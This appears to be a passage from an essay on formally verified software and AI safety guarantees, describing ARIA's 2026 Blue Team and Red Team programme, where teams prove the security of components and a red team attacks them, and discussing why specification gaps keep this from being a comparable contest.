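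Some defenders add that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. The Signal project makes this more plausible for software by showing how much of the labour AI can take over. But even when proofs take less work, proving that a program never harms anything else is harder than proving that it withstands attacks, because the specification has to describe everything the program might affect, not just the program's own behaviour.

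### The nearest thing to a contest

There is no known proposal since 2025 for a scored contest on AI safety guarantees, though a small or recent one may exist. ARIA's cybersecurity programme comes closest. Its May 2026 call sought three to six "Blue Teams" to build important software components and prove their security properties, with AI doing much of the work. One independent "Red Team" would then attack the results. No organisation could serve on both sides.

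The work runs in eight-week cycles. The Blue Teams have six weeks to build and verify a component against a stated specification and a description of what attackers can do. The Red Team, which can watch the whole process, then has one week to break it. In the last week, the Blue Teams study the Red Team's report and choose a new target. ARIA wants the report to include everything needed to reproduce a successful attack, so the attack serves as a counterexample that others can check.

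This arrangement tests whether the specification covers the relevant dangers, which SV-COMP and VNN-COMP take for granted. Suppose a Blue Team proves that nobody can log in without the current password, and the Red Team finds that anyone can reset the password. The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't cover resets. ARIA says it has a Red Team because specifications may be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use.

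ARIA's exercise with Blue and Red Teams is not yet a contest, because each Blue Team proposes its own target. A team whose component survives may have done better work, or it may have chosen an easier component. To compare teams, ARIA would have to give several of them the same component and the same description of the attackers, and have the Red Team spend equal effort on each. It could then count invalid proofs, gaps in specifications and failed assumptions separately, since a proof checker can detect only invalid proofs.
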